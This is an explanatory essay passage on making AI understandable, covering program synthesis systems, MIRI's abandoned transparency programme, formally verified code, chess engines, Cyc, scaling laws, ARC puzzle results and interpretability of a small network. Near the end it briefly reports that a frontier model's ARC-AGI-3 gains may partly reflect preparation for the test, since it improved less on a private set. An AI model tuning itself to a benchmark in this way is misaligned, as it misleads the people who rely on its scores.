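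2. It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common, including pieces that appear only after it rewrites a solution in an equivalent form. It adds a piece to the library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions.
3. It makes up practice tasks by running random programs built from the library, and trains the network on these and on the real tasks it has solved. It knows a correct program for each made-up task, because it started from the program.

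DreamCoder's solution for sorting a list of numbers shows how the parts build on each other. It had made a part that selects the items meeting some condition, used that to make a part that finds the largest number, and used that in turn to make one that finds the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest number for each n in turn. DreamCoder found this solution within minutes. Its designers estimated that a brute-force search using only the basic instructions would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

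Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of the text-editing problems from a program synthesis competition before any learning and 79.6% afterwards. The competition's best entry had solved 82.4% with more computing power, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% when given the same amount. DreamCoder also worked from data on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first added tools for working with vectors to its library, and after eight cycles it had found formulas for 93% of the laws and identities.

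The network that guides DreamCoder is opaque, but this does little harm, because a solution has to pass its tests and a person can read it without knowing why the network suggested it. The library is harder to read than a good programmer's code, since its parts have no names and a reader has to work out what each is for. A bigger limitation is that people chose the tasks and the basic instructions. They chose tasks that a program of a few dozen instructions could solve, and nobody knows a program that short for recognising a face.

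### Language models as guessers

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, takes its guesses from a large language model. The user supplies a program that scores solutions and an outline with one function left to write. FunSearch shows the language model a few earlier versions of the function that scored well and asks for a better one. It runs the new function, discards it if it crashes, and otherwise stores it with its score. It repeats this perhaps a million times. It keeps several separate populations of functions so that it doesn't end up with only the descendants of one lucky early version, and it occasionally replaces the worst populations with copies from the best.

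One of FunSearch's successes was on a bigger version of a puzzle from the card game Set. Each of the 81 cards has four features, such as colour, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards make a set if, for every feature, their values are all the same or all different. The largest collection of cards that contains no set has 20. Mathematicians ask the same question about cards with more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch wrote a short program that builds one with 512.

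Mathematicians could read the code for clues about how to find a better list of cards, while they would have learned little about this from the list of 512 cards alone. In a related problem, they noticed that FunSearch's program treated certain groups of features interchangeably. They limited the next search to solutions with this symmetry, and it found a better result.

AlphaEvolve, from the same company in 2025, works on whole programs of up to hundreds of lines. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google preferred this rule to one from a trained network partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

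Both systems need an automatic score, which is a serious obstacle to finding AGI in the same way. A candidate for the simple core would be a learning procedure, which has to learn for some time before anyone can tell how good it is. If each candidate takes an hour to test, testing a million would take 114 years on one machine. Developers could test small versions first, but the research on algorithmic progress found that some of the most valuable innovations show almost no benefit at small scale.

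### Ndea and the 10,000 lines

Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, think program synthesis deserves the kind of effort that has gone into deep learning. Chollet is known for Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and for ARC, a series of puzzles that each have a hidden rule the solver must work out from a few examples. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), Knoop and Chollet argued that deep learning alone would not be enough for these puzzles. Three months later they announced a company, Ndea. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* (2025), they thought program synthesis was about where deep learning had been in 2012, and Chollet gave them "a small but real chance" of a breakthrough. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Ndea with a team of 15.

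The plan Chollet described in 2025 resembles DreamCoder on a much larger scale. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, a deep network would extract reusable ideas from huge amounts of data and store them in a shared library. For each new problem, the network would suggest promising ideas from the library, and a search would combine them into a program. Any useful new ideas would go into the library.

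By March 2026 he was describing something that relied less on existing methods. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of an interview he gave that month, reports that Ndea wants to replace the trained network itself with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. The standard way to make this precise is to minimise

(bits in the program) + (bits needed to correct the program's mistakes).

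Suppose the data are 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Listing them takes 1,000 bits. Correcting one mistake takes about 10 bits, enough to identify which of the 1,000 answers is wrong. A 50-bit rule that gets 20 answers wrong therefore takes 50 + 200 = 250 bits in total, while a 300-bit rule that gets everything right takes 300. The 50-bit rule is the better choice despite its mistakes, because the 300-bit rule probably fits some accidents in the data. Chollet expects models chosen this way to need much less data than neural networks and to cope better with new situations.

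Chollet calls the method for finding such models "symbolic descent". To deserve the name, it would have to show which change to a wrong program would make it less wrong, as the gradient does for weights. DreamCoder's network and FunSearch's language model provide a rough substitute. If Ndea has something much better, that would be a major discovery, and Chollet's own odds reflect this. Summify gives the approach a 10 to 15% chance of success.

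One chapter of Y Combinator's interview, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), is titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to Summify, Chollet thinks it might, and he thinks AGI could arrive by 2030. The program would be a small engine that works on a large store of knowledge, rather like the scientific method. He can believe this and still give Ndea modest odds, since somebody else could find the program.

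The figure of 10,000 lines is less bold than it sounds, since Karpathy's nanochat is shorter than that. Chollet differs from the big AI companies mainly in wanting the code to produce short programs that a person could read one at a time, rather than billions of weights. The store of knowledge might still be enormous. It would resemble Cyc with machine-written entries, and reading a few of them would not be enough to predict what the whole system would do.

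Another way is to leave out the neural network altogether. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which looks for the program that best compresses the examples in an ARC puzzle. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest where to start, and AlexNot makes random changes to its best programs and keeps the improvements. Every step of its reasoning is readable. It solves only a minority of the harder puzzles, though at a tiny cost. A second version recovered known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse and noisy measurements. Case and Danger found that AlexNot and a neural network did better together than either alone, and they don't want AI to go back to purely symbolic methods.

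### MIRI's alternative to gradient descent

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, tried to find a transparent replacement for gradient descent, which went further than looking for readable programs. This effort grew out of the institute's work since 2014 on describing good reasoning mathematically in cases where AIXI fails to, such as an agent that is smaller than its environment and has to reason about itself. The institute also studied how to give a sensible probability to a mathematical statement, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi, before there is time to calculate the answer.

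Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had given MIRI money. In 2017 he explained why he doubted that this research would help. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI was an unsatisfying account of reasoning, and that any advanced AI would be worrying if nobody could describe what it was doing. But he knew of no case in which a complete description from first principles had helped anyone design, predict or repair a real AI system. If such descriptions were going to be useful for advanced AI, he expected some sign of it in existing AI, especially if the two turned out to be similar.

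Dewey also gave weight to reviews of five MIRI papers that his organisation had requested from seven professors and a graduate student. Some reviewers thought parts of the work novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it would do little to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research. Dewey preferred to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's research would significantly help if it matured and little other safety research took place, and 10% after allowing for the other research. He still wanted some of MIRI's research to continue, because hardly anyone else would do it.

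Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought Bayes' rule and the theories of Shannon and Turing were better examples of basic theory proving useful. Graham's spam filter is a small example in his favor, since its formula came from Bayes' rule, but the formula would have been useless without the messages Graham had collected.

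In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares announced a programme that MIRI had begun the year before. It aimed in part to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", meaning any search for something that scores well, and to design them for transparency from the start. The new methods were meant to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but they did not have to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares said they would not be classifying images of cats any time soon. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to older, hand-written AI, and to test some of its harder safety problems in software.

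He disclosed little about the methods because the institute had a new policy of keeping most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. The ideas came from him, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of the work about three years earlier. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language that makes programmers think carefully about the types of data each function accepts and returns.

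Soares gave several reasons for the secrecy. Explaining half-finished ideas takes time, and he didn't think outsiders would get much from them. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry about whether an idea was safe to publish. Soares also thought that a better theory of optimisation might help people build dangerous AI sooner. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so the square root of "between 3.9 and 4.1" is "between 1.97 and 2.03". This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Probability theory, however, was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. He thought it would be very hard to know in advance which of the two a new idea would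 resemble.

He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. In the discussion under Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, a doctoral student working on similar problems feared spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what an alternative to neural networks could look like. He argued that any model that recognises cats will be very complicated. The best he could suggest was a model made of reusable units, each small enough for a person to grasp, with few connections between them.

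Steiner's objection is a good one. A transparent search method might still find a solution that nobody can follow, just as gradient descent can be explained in a few lines but produces opaque networks. To avoid this, MIRI's method would have had to favour understandable solutions over opaque ones that scored better, and it would probably have performed somewhat worse as a result on anything as messy as a photograph.

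In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that none of his colleagues expected the research to end soon. In December 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the programme and said its research leaders were shifting much of their attention to finding something more promising. This is weak evidence that no transparent alternative exists, because a small group had worked on the programme for about three years and outsiders could not check or continue the work. It still has some weight because the people who gave up on the idea had believed in it more than almost anyone else.

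In 2018 Soares wrote that people could probably reach AGI without clear concepts of optimisation, since evolution, a process without understanding, had produced human intelligence. The programme was an attempt to develop those concepts before AGI was built.

### Programs with proofs

By 2026 language models were writing large amounts of conventional software, which people can in principle read. They were also writing proofs about software, so that people could rely on a program without reading all of it. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries.

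The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes. These tests can't try every input, since two 64-bit numbers alone have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements, roughly of the form "no input up to this size will make the program crash", and proved them. According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина, the proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where other software can call a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

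Some proofs failed because the statement being proved was false, and this exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

The 180 million lines of proofs reported in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) would take almost six years to read at one line per second, day and night. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages, but Claude's computer-checked version has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Nobody needs to read these proofs. A person has to understand the statement being proved and trust the checker, which is small compared with the proofs.

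This could give people a justified belief about what an AI will do, which is part of what they wanted from an understood AI. But the guarantees cover only the stated properties of programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. Somebody also has to be able to state the property exactly. That is easy for "never writes outside its own memory", but nobody has an exact statement of "recognises a cat" or "gives good business advice". Anyone who had one would already understand a good deal about how to build the machine.

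A developer could still prove a more modest claim about a capable AI, such as that the surrounding software always responds to the off switch. That would be valuable even if the AI itself stayed opaque.

### Could an opaque AI write a readable one?

If large networks can write good software, perhaps one could write a readable AI to replace itself. They have done this on a very small scale. In November 2026, a group led by Rikiya Takehi at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written the weights of a small Go-playing network directly, without gradient descent. Toumbourou (2026) then gave Claude Fable 5.2 a stricter version of this challenge in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*.

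The task was to recognise handwritten digits with a network of 5,994 weights. Claude had to write code that set every weight, and the rules banned fitting, regression and search. It had 50 attempts, which it could also use to take measurements. After each attempt, it saw which digits the network had mistaken for which others.

Claude began with detectors for lines at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the ten digits, which got 71% of the images right. It added detectors for loops and corners, and by the eighteenth attempt accuracy had reached 83%. The biggest later improvement came at attempt 31, when Claude used measurements it had taken to rebuild the part that makes the final decision, and accuracy rose to 89%. That run ended at 91.3%, and two others ended at 88.3% and 91.2%. Gradient descent gets about as far in 50 steps, and with more steps it can reach well over 95%.

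Toumbourou could explain what each part of the network was for, because Claude had built it much as an engineer in the 1990s would have. Like Graham with his spam filter, Claude did better once it set the numbers from measurements of the data, and it combined the evidence in a similar way. So an opaque system can write a readable network, at least for a problem that people already knew how to break into parts.

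Takehi's group also had Astra repair an existing network, a language model with about 800 million weights that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) reports that Astra changed 131,072 of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The same approach did not significantly improve a second model without this fault, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from any one place in the network. An AI trying to write out everything such a network does would face the same problem throughout. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from people's earlier experiments.

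AI systems have helped design their successors, but so far those successors have also been trained networks. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. In October 2026 the start-up Recursive released Flint, a programming model that its chief executive said AI had built and improved in almost every respect. Recursive's system proposed ideas, tested them and decided what to do next. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026), the system began with a design of 35 billion weights and settled on 40 billion, of which Flint uses 2.5 billion for each word. Flint is small by 2026 standards and runs on a laptop, but it is as opaque as other language models.

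Recursive asked for a fast and capable model, not a readable one, so Flint doesn't show that AI would fail to produce a readable one if asked. Nobody has yet produced a readable system with anything like the general ability of the models that would write it. A model might find a better learning procedure and write it in a few thousand clear lines, but what that procedure learned could be as opaque as before. Or it might write out the knowledge itself as code, and people could then read any part of it but probably never all of it. Either approach would make capable AI more readable, but the opaque system would have come first.

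## How hand-written and small systems have fared against large trained ones

Programmers have built very strong chess programs both by hand and by training, and a match between two of them gives an exact score. A chess program has two main parts, a search that looks ahead through possible moves and replies and an evaluation that gives each position a number for how good it is.

Deep Blue's engineers wrote both its search and its evaluation of positions. The evaluation recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file or a gap in the pawns around a king. The team set most of the features' values by hand, with advice from grandmasters. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined up to 200 million positions a second.

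AlphaZero replaced the hand-written evaluation with a trained network. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 155 games, lost 6 and drawn the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading hand-written program. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, although evaluating each one took much more arithmetic. McCarthy had complained that chess programs used computation to make up for something their designers didn't understand. AlphaZero needed far fewer positions, but its designers hadn't worked out what was missing; the network learned it in training, using about 5,000 specialised chips.

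### Stockfish changes its evaluation

The two programs ran on different hardware, so some people thought the match unfair. Stockfish's volunteer developers made a better comparison in August 2020, when they put a small trained network into Stockfish and played the new version against the old one. In 60,000 fast games the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. With a draw as half a point, it scored 63.04%. Chess players convert a score s into a difference in Elo rating with this formula:

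difference = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.6304 / 0.3696) ≈ 93

A second test, with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89. This was a large improvement for a program that years of hand tuning had already made far stronger than any person.

The network had only about 10 million weights. Its inputs record where each piece stands relative to the king, and most moves change only a few of them, so the program can update its previous sums instead of starting again. That makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers used the old Stockfish, with its hand-written evaluation, to search millions of positions to a moderate depth, then trained the network to predict the resulting scores without searching. They deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023.

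Chess provides evidence against hand-written evaluations but not against small networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open project that copied AlphaZero's method, uses much larger networks than Stockfish, but Stockfish has usually beaten it since adopting a small neural network to evaluate positions.

People still write the search, and its central idea, alpha-beta pruning, is clean. If you have found a move that keeps the game level, and you see that another move lets your opponent win your queen for nothing, you can reject the second move without looking at the other replies to it. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (four by each side) means about 2 trillion final positions. Pruning cuts this to about 3 million if the program tries the best moves first, and mathematicians have proved that pruning never changes the answer.

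People succeeded in writing the part of a chess program that they could state exactly, which was the search. The rules of chess define a legal reply, but nobody could write down everything that makes a position good. Stockfish's search is only partly clean, because it has many shortcuts that sometimes miss a good move. The developers keep a shortcut if the program wins more games with it over tens of thousands of trials. Anyone can read the code for these shortcuts, but often nobody can explain why a particular setting works best.

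A network can also replace some of the searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network of 270 million weights on positions that Stockfish had scored. Without looking ahead, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Stockfish is still far stronger, using a much smaller network and a good search.

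### Cyc

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984, was the most determined attempt to write down common sense by hand. He wanted to enter, as sentences of logic, what encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already knows it, such as that dead people stay dead or that a cup must be upright to hold coffee. In 1986 he estimated that the project would need about 250,000 rules. He expected that some time in the 1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

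That never happened. In *Cyc: Obituary for the greatest monument to logical AGI*, Liu (2025) put the project's total at 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about $7 per assertion, and 120 times as many assertions as Lenat had estimated.

In a well-known story, Cyc's programmers told it about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc's database included the fact that people have no electrical parts. Cyc inferred that Fred had electrical parts while he was shaving, and returned a query about whether he was still a person. The programmers could see exactly which facts had led to the query and could add another to prevent it, but there were always more cases like this one.

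Cyc didn't stay clean either. A general method for drawing conclusions from millions of sentences was far too slow, so its engineers added faster methods for particular kinds of question. By 2023 there were more than 1,100 of these, according to Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*.

Cyc did find some customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, which used it to turn medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. There are few direct comparisons between hand-written systems and trained networks, but a rough one is possible in chemistry. In Project Halo, which reported in 2004, Lenat's company and two other teams each translated 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus into logic. Their programs then answered new questions at about the level of the median student taking the American Advanced Placement exam,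 and could give a reason for each answer. This was a real success for hand-written knowledge, but it cost about $10,000 a page, and people had to translate the questions into logic too. Cyc's large store of general knowledge also gave it no obvious advantage over its rivals. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which had no hand-written chemistry knowledge, had scored 4 out of 5 on the whole exam.

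Underfunding alone doesn't seem to explain why Cyc fared worse than trained networks, which were useful long before AI companies spent more than $200 million on a single model. Three people built the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and they trained it on two gaming graphics cards.

### The scaling law

If each of Cyc's assertions is worth ten words, the whole collection comes to 300 million words. Language models train on thousands of times as much text, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind measured how much this helps. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

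L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because nobody can always predict the next word a person will write. The other two terms are the error added by having too few weights and too little text. Doubling the number of weights cuts the error from having too few by about a fifth.

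DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Most of the avoidable error came from having too little text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes only slightly more computation to train, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test, scoring about 67.5% against 60% on an exam covering 57 subjects. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the original fit. Their corrected fit brings the two models' predicted losses closer together, but Chinchilla's is still lower, at about 1.98 against 2.00.

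Chinchilla shows that a smaller network can be the better one, but the formula also limits how small it can be. With 7 million weights, the second term is about 1.9, so the error could never fall below 3.6 however much text the model read. At that error, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of under 3%. Chinchilla's 70 billion weights would allow about 17%. This is a rough extrapolation, because the models in the study all had far more than 7 million weights. The formula also applies only to networks of this general design, and it might not hold for a learning procedure like the one Byrnes expects. But nobody has yet found a design that avoids this limit for ordinary language, perhaps because language refers to so many separate facts.

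The formula predicts how well a model imitates text, which is now only part of how models improve. Since 2024 companies have also trained them by reinforcement on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out long attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Companies also let the finished model do more computation before it answers, and the amount can vary widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle after 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version built to think for longer used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

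### The leading systems of late 2026

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. All three are large trained networks, and their makers do not publish how many weights each model has.

Some other companies let anyone download their models, so their sizes are known. Open models reached about a trillion weights in July 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2. It uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Much of the network consists of blocks called experts. Most layers have 384 of them, of which a small trained component picks eight for each token. At one byte per weight, the file is about a terabyte. Kimi K2 has about 600 times as many weights as the largest version of GPT-2.

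The finished products also contain a good deal of ordinary software, which lets the model run code, search files and start copies of itself to share the work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked it for a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and working network drivers.

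### The ARC puzzles

Small systems have done best on Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that shapes fall, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. The solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are little use.

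For several years, small readable programs beat large networks on the ARC grid puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3 scored 0% on a public set. The best single brute-force program later reached 40%.

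Trained networks took the lead in 2024 by continuing to learn during the test. Contestants ran gradient descent on each new puzzle's examples before answering it, and the top score rose to 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The best contest entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. Extra software that made it check and revise its answers raised its score to 54% and the cost to $31 a puzzle.

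### Tiny networks

The 2025 contest also gave prizes to some very small networks. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and starts each puzzle with no prior training. It uses gradient descent to look for the shortest description of that one puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of a public set of the original puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), has 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer and a kind of scratchpad. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times and then uses it to revise the answer. Reusing the same network makes up for its small size. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9%. A network with twice as many layers did worse on hard sudokus.

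Its abilities are narrower than these scores suggest. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy that scored 40%. The network receives a label for each puzzle along with the grid, and when the researchers replaced the labels with wrong ones, the score fell to zero. They suggest that the label may let the network retrieve a solution it has stored for that puzzle. If so, it can't solve a new puzzle without first training on the examples. The 40% also depended on a vote across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. With a single try, the network scored 29.25%. It reached nearly all of its final score after one round of revision, so the repeated revision that gives the model its name contributed little after training.

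Researchers have since made the design simpler and better. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced the separate answer and scratchpad with one list of numbers, updated by the rule

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

Here the value of *a* varies along the list. Numbers with an *a* of 1 change completely at every step, while those with an *a* of 1/49 change slowly. The program reads its answer only from the slower half. This cleaner design scored 5.4 points higher on the original puzzles and half a point higher on ARC-AGI-2.

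Slightly larger networks have done much better. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a network with 75 million weights solved about 76% of the original public puzzles and 17% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones. Training and answering took a little over four hours on one H100. At about $3 an hour, the price implied by Karpathy's nanochat, that is roughly three cents for each of the 400 original puzzles. Cognizant's researchers had built the network to guide an evolutionary search by supplying it with candidates, but the search disappointed them and the network turned out to be the better solver.

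### Where the three versions stand

By late 2026 AI had beaten the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In the 2026 contest, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative, scored 91.25% with a system that used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

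ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that by December, Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% with the standard software, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves.

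The table puts these results together. The percentages come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Year | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single brute-force program search | by 2024 | 40% | | | At most about $0.10 a puzzle |
| AlexNot, program search without a network | 2026 | | 13.33% | | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| CompressARC, 76,000 weights | 2025 | 20% | 4% | | 20 minutes a puzzle on a gaming card |
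| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million weights | 2025 | 45% | 8% | | |
| Cognizant's network, 75 million weights | 2026 | 76% | 17% | | About $0.03 a puzzle |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 2026 | | | 62.7% | $26,000 for the whole test |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 2026 | | | 99.9% | $19,000 for the whole test |

Some of the large models' progress may come from preparation for the tests. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on a private collection of similar games. But designers also prepare small systems for the puzzles, by building in the layout of the grids and training the systems on thousands of recoloured and rotated copies.

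Results on ARC show that a small, cheap system can do well at a kind of reasoning that GPT-3 failed at. They are weaker evidence that a small system could be generally intelligent, because these small systems can only solve puzzles, whereas Opus 5 can solve them and do many other things. The tiny networks are also not readable, since nobody can understand seven million unlabelled weights by looking at them. AlexNot is readable, but it solves only about one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in seven.

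### Do hybrid systems vindicate symbolic AI?

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates explicit facts and rules step by step. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that the industry had quietly adopted this approach, because its best models now write and run ordinary code. For example, xAI's Grok 4 answered about 25% of the questions on a very hard exam without tools and about 39% with them. AlphaZero also counts as a hybrid by his description, since people wrote its search algorithm.

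The ARC results give him more evidence. Asked directly, GPT-4o solved 5% of one set of the original puzzles. Greenblatt, who disputed Byrnes's forecast, solved 43% by having the same model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and testing them on the examples. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the network that had won the 2025 contest and scored 31.53% on ARC-AGI-2, more than either system had scored alone. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a hybrid, since nobody would have trusted 17 million lines from a language model without a program to check them.

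Even a network on its own may use symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

The usual reply is that McCarthy and Lenat had a different kind of symbolic AI in mind, one in which people would write the knowledge. In a modern agent, people supply general tools, such as a programming language or a proof checker, and the trained network determines what gets written with them. Nobody told Astra to describe games as logical rules. Sutton's argument also allows for this, since search was one of the two general methods he recommended.

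Extra software sometimes helps by improving a model's memory rather than by adding symbols or hand-written rules. Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning instead of only the notes Astra chose to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for an older model, from 7.8% to 38.3%, when it could keep its chain of thought and summarise old material.

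In 2024 DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with systems that wrote formal proofs for a computer to check. A year later, DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold with language models that wrote ordinary prose and used no proof checker. The Riemann proof then relied on a checker again. Checkers seem to matter most when an argument is too long for people to check.

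Marcus correctly predicted that networks would work better with exact tools, and anyone who thought networks would make such tools unnecessary was wrong. But his correct prediction doesn't support the older hope that builders would understand their AI. People can read the code an agent writes and trust a proof that a checker accepts, but the trained network still determines which code or proof to attempt, and the programming language and proof checker do nothing without it.

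## How far large trained networks can be understood

A trained network is opaque at first because nobody chose its weights, but researchers can sometimes work out what the weights do. They have done this almost completely for a few small networks. They have also explained many parts of language models and some of the models' answers, but nobody can yet explain a whole language model.

### A network that adds by turning dials

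Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed the inner workings of a small transformer that had learned to add modulo 113. This means the count returns to 0 after 112, much as a clock returns to 1 after 12, so 70 + 60 is 17. The network has roughly 227,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions. It eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it had not only memorized its training answers.

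The network adds two numbers using rotations, whereas a programmer would add them directly and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. Its method is like turning a pointer on a dial with 113 marks, numbered 0 to 112, where the pointer moves 14 marks for every unit of a number. For 70 it moves 980 marks, which is eight full turns and another 76 marks. For 60 it makes seven full turns and moves another 49. Together, the two rotations take the pointer to 76 + 49 = 125, which is mark 12. The answer, 17, is also at mark 12, because 17 × 14 is two full turns plus 12. Since the pointer wraps round the dial, the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113.

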